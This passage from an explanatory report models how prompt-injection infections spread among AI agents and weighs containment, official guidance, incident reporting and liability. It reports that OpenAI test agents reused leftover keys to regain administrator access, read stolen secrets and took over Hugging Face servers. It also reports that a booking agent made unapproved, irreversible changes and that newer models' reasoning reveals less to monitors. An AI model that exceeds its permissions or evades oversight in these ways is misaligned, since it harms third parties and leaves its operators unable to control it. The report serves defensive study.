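Suppose someone supervises ten agents, each of which asks for approval 30 times a day. If each request takes 15 seconds to read, the supervisor spends 75 minutes a day reading them. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the supervisor will see a harmful one about every three days, among hundreds of harmless ones. The OpenClaw owner who gave up on approvals had been spending only 20 to 30 minutes a day on them.

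The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring a supervisor's approval only for actions that could do serious harm or be hard to undo, and having the system's designers, rather than the agent, decide which actions those are. If only one request in ten needed approval, the supervisor would spend seven and a half minutes a day on approvals. But an infection can spread through actions that look trivial, such as the email replies that the FBI's approval rule doesn't cover.

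For actions of moderate risk, the six agencies suggest having several AI agents approve one another's decisions. This saves people's time, but agents built on similar models make many of the same mistakes. Checks against evidence are therefore more reliable, such as those made by the layer that traced every claim.

### Shortening the infection

Operators can shorten an infection by giving agents keys that expire quickly, restarting them from a clean copy, or removing their permissions automatically when they behave oddly. The six agencies recommend all three, as well as limits that interrupt long-running tasks.

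A limit on messages per hour slows an infection, but it lowers R, the average number of agents each infected agent infects, only if something eventually ends each agent's infection. An infected agent limited to one message an hour can still reach a hundred others in just over four days, but only five if someone cleans it after five hours. Rate limits are therefore most useful for gaining time to detect and repair infected agents.

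A restart must also remove every copy of the infection. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that agents from earlier, finished runs had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI then rebuilt the affected servers, database and storage, which takes far longer than restarting an agent.

### How many agents need protection

An outbreak can stop even if some agents remain vulnerable. Suppose a share v of agents can neither catch the infection nor pass it on. Only the remaining 1 − v of contacts can lead to a new infection, so R falls to R × (1 − v). This is below 1 when

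v > 1 − 1/R

If each infected agent would infect three others on average (R = 3), two thirds of the agents need protection to stop the spread. At R = 1.5, one third do. If the protection works on only 80% of the agents that have it, the required share rises to (1 − 1/R)/0.8.

| R | Share needed if protection always works | Share needed if it works on 80% of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 42% |
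| 2 | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 6 | 83% | Not enough, even if every agent has it |

An agent that cannot run harmful commands but still forwards the infection does not count as protected here.

The formula underestimates how much protection is needed when protected agents are clustered. Suppose two thirds of agents belong to companies that protect all their agents, and the rest belong to companies that protect none. According to the formula, this should stop an infection with R = 3. But if agents write mostly to colleagues, an infection inside an unprotected company meets hardly any protected agents, and R there stays close to 3. The infection may die out eventually, but only after it has reached every agent in the company.

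Hubs can make the formula even more misleading. In a system of 90 workers with 2 contacts each and 10 orchestrators with 20 each, the average is 3.8 contacts. At a 30% chance of spread per contact, R appears to be 1.14 and protecting about 12% of the agents seems enough. However, more than half of all contacts (200 of 380) lead to an orchestrator, which then exposes 20 others. An agent at the end of a randomly chosen contact has 11.5 contacts on average, so R is about 3.4, and random protection would have to cover 71% of agents. Protecting only the ten orchestrators would work much better, because the workers alone would have an R of 2 × (180/380) × 0.3 = 0.28.

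Every version of this calculation can be wrong if the agents share software. A filter that stops 80% of attacks may stop the same four out of five on every agent. No agent is then protected against the fifth, and its R is still 3.

### What containment costs

Isolation removes the benefits of working together along with the risk. In the research-lab tests, teams that could not exchange messages did far worse than teams that could. OpenAI lost the use of some of its models instead. By 23 July it had shut down all work using the family of models behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it.

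Using a variety of models could lower the chance that each contact spreads an infection. If half of a company's agents ran on a model that a given attack could not fool, R would fall from 3 to 1.5. But the company would have to test, update and pay for both models, and mixed teams have often performed worse than teams using only the stronger model. An attacker might also find a text that works on both. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, the same attack fooled a small OpenAI model and a small Google model every time, and spread between different agent programs without being rewritten.

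Automatic containment can cause an outage of its own, as Amazon's outage in October 2025 showed. A detector that checks 1,000 healthy agents once a day and wrongly flags 1% of them will disconnect ten a day. If one of those is an orchestrator, its whole team stops. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations unable to see how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more than they need to.

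A milder automatic response would limit this damage. For instance, the software could stop a suspicious agent from sending messages while letting it continue to read and draft. If the alarm proves false, the owner loses some time but not the work. The six agencies similarly recommend designs that keep some functions running when others fail.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is working on all three parts of the formula. To reduce contacts, it now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program away from the real one), behind two separate layers of network restrictions. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing services that agents could use to bypass these layers, as they did with the package store. To lower the chance of spread per contact, it plans to train models to resist manipulation through unverified channels.

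The clearest improvement is in response time. On 19 July a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43 the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. If the staff on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under that rule, the agents would have stopped by about 13:03, before they read the secrets.

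The rule also makes pausing the default. When responders found the message board on 27 June, they let the test continue, so earlier detection alone would not have helped. OpenAI is also developing tools to stop all tests of a given kind at once and to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it says so with hindsight. The monitoring relies partly on reading models' written reasoning, and Nolan reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. If that trend continues, alerts based on what agents do, such as the one from the security tool on 19 July, will matter more.

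### Official guidance

The six-agency guide, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. People who give OpenClaw their email and files already ignore this advice. The guide also advises organisations to prioritise being able to contain and reverse mistakes over efficiency. It is not binding, and it lists dozens of measures without ranking them or estimating their cost, so a small company would struggle to decide which to adopt first. After the Hugging Face attack, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated much of the guide's advice, including strict controls on how agents interact and a way to halt them.

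The American practices from October address incidents like OpenAI's more specifically, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies warn companies not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). This advice will be hard to follow. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read. People can still investigate the alerts and test the monitors.

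These practices define an incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The agencies count an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so a self-replicating prompt could infect thousands of agents without meeting this definition. Many of the recommended controls would still slow it.

Other American standards for agents are at an earlier stage. In August 2025, NIST proposed sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative covers how agents prove their identity, what they may do and how products from different makers work together. NIST staff are also writing a series on agents' identities and permissions, which includes *Design Tenets for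 Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until 18 December.

### Reporting an incident

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to Nolan, they have 15 days to do so, or two days in the most severe cases. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the takeover of the German wiki, but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the report was on time.

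No American law required OpenAI to disclose that incident. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover such events. OpenAI has promised its own disclosure rules, but a company can change or abandon a voluntary policy.

Even a two-day reporting deadline is too slow to stop an outbreak, since OpenAI's agents took over several of Hugging Face's server clusters within a day. Reports can still help other companies fix the same weakness and help investigators combine what each victim knows. In this case, each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two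 of the credentials.

Article 55 applies to the makers of certain powerful models. If an infection spread among agents running on a small open model, the companies using those agents might have no duty under Article 55 to report it.

### Agents with different owners

Suppose a stranger's email contains an instruction that infects Ben's agent and spreads to Ana's, which then deletes a client's files. The stranger is to blame but may be impossible to find. Ben left his sandbox off, Ana let her agent delete files without asking, and the agent's maker chose the default settings. There is no general rule yet for dividing the loss among them. The National Law Review lists responsibility for an agent's unauthorised actions as an open question.

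Official advice puts most of the responsibility on whoever runs each agent. The six agencies tell organisations to decide in their own policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. This works within one company, but Ben's policy cannot bind Ana. Neither can read the other's logs, so it is also hard to work out what happened. If agents sign their messages, Ana can prove that the instruction came from Ben's agent, but she cannot prove whether that agent was acting for Ben or was infected.

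In Australia, a single agent acting for a gym customer made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to review what their agents do, especially where other users may be affected, and advised online services to fix weaknesses that agents could exploit. Both precautions are sensible, but neither gives the other customer a way to get their place back.

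In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the American guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance asks companies to accept outside reports and coordinate with those affected, but it is voluntary, and a victim must first find out whose agent did the damage. Companies have begun to take such disputes to court. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's agent broke the rules for identifying itself while collecting data from Amazon's systems.

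Voluntary protection may cover too few agents to end an outbreak, because owners have too little reason to switch it on. Ben bears the inconvenience of a sandbox, while much of the benefit goes to Ana and everyone her agent writes to. Once most other agents have one, Ben has even less reason to use his. Software makers could avoid much of this problem by switching the protection on by default. Making owners liable for infections their agents pass on would give them a reason to leave it on, but only if investigators could trace the infections back to them.
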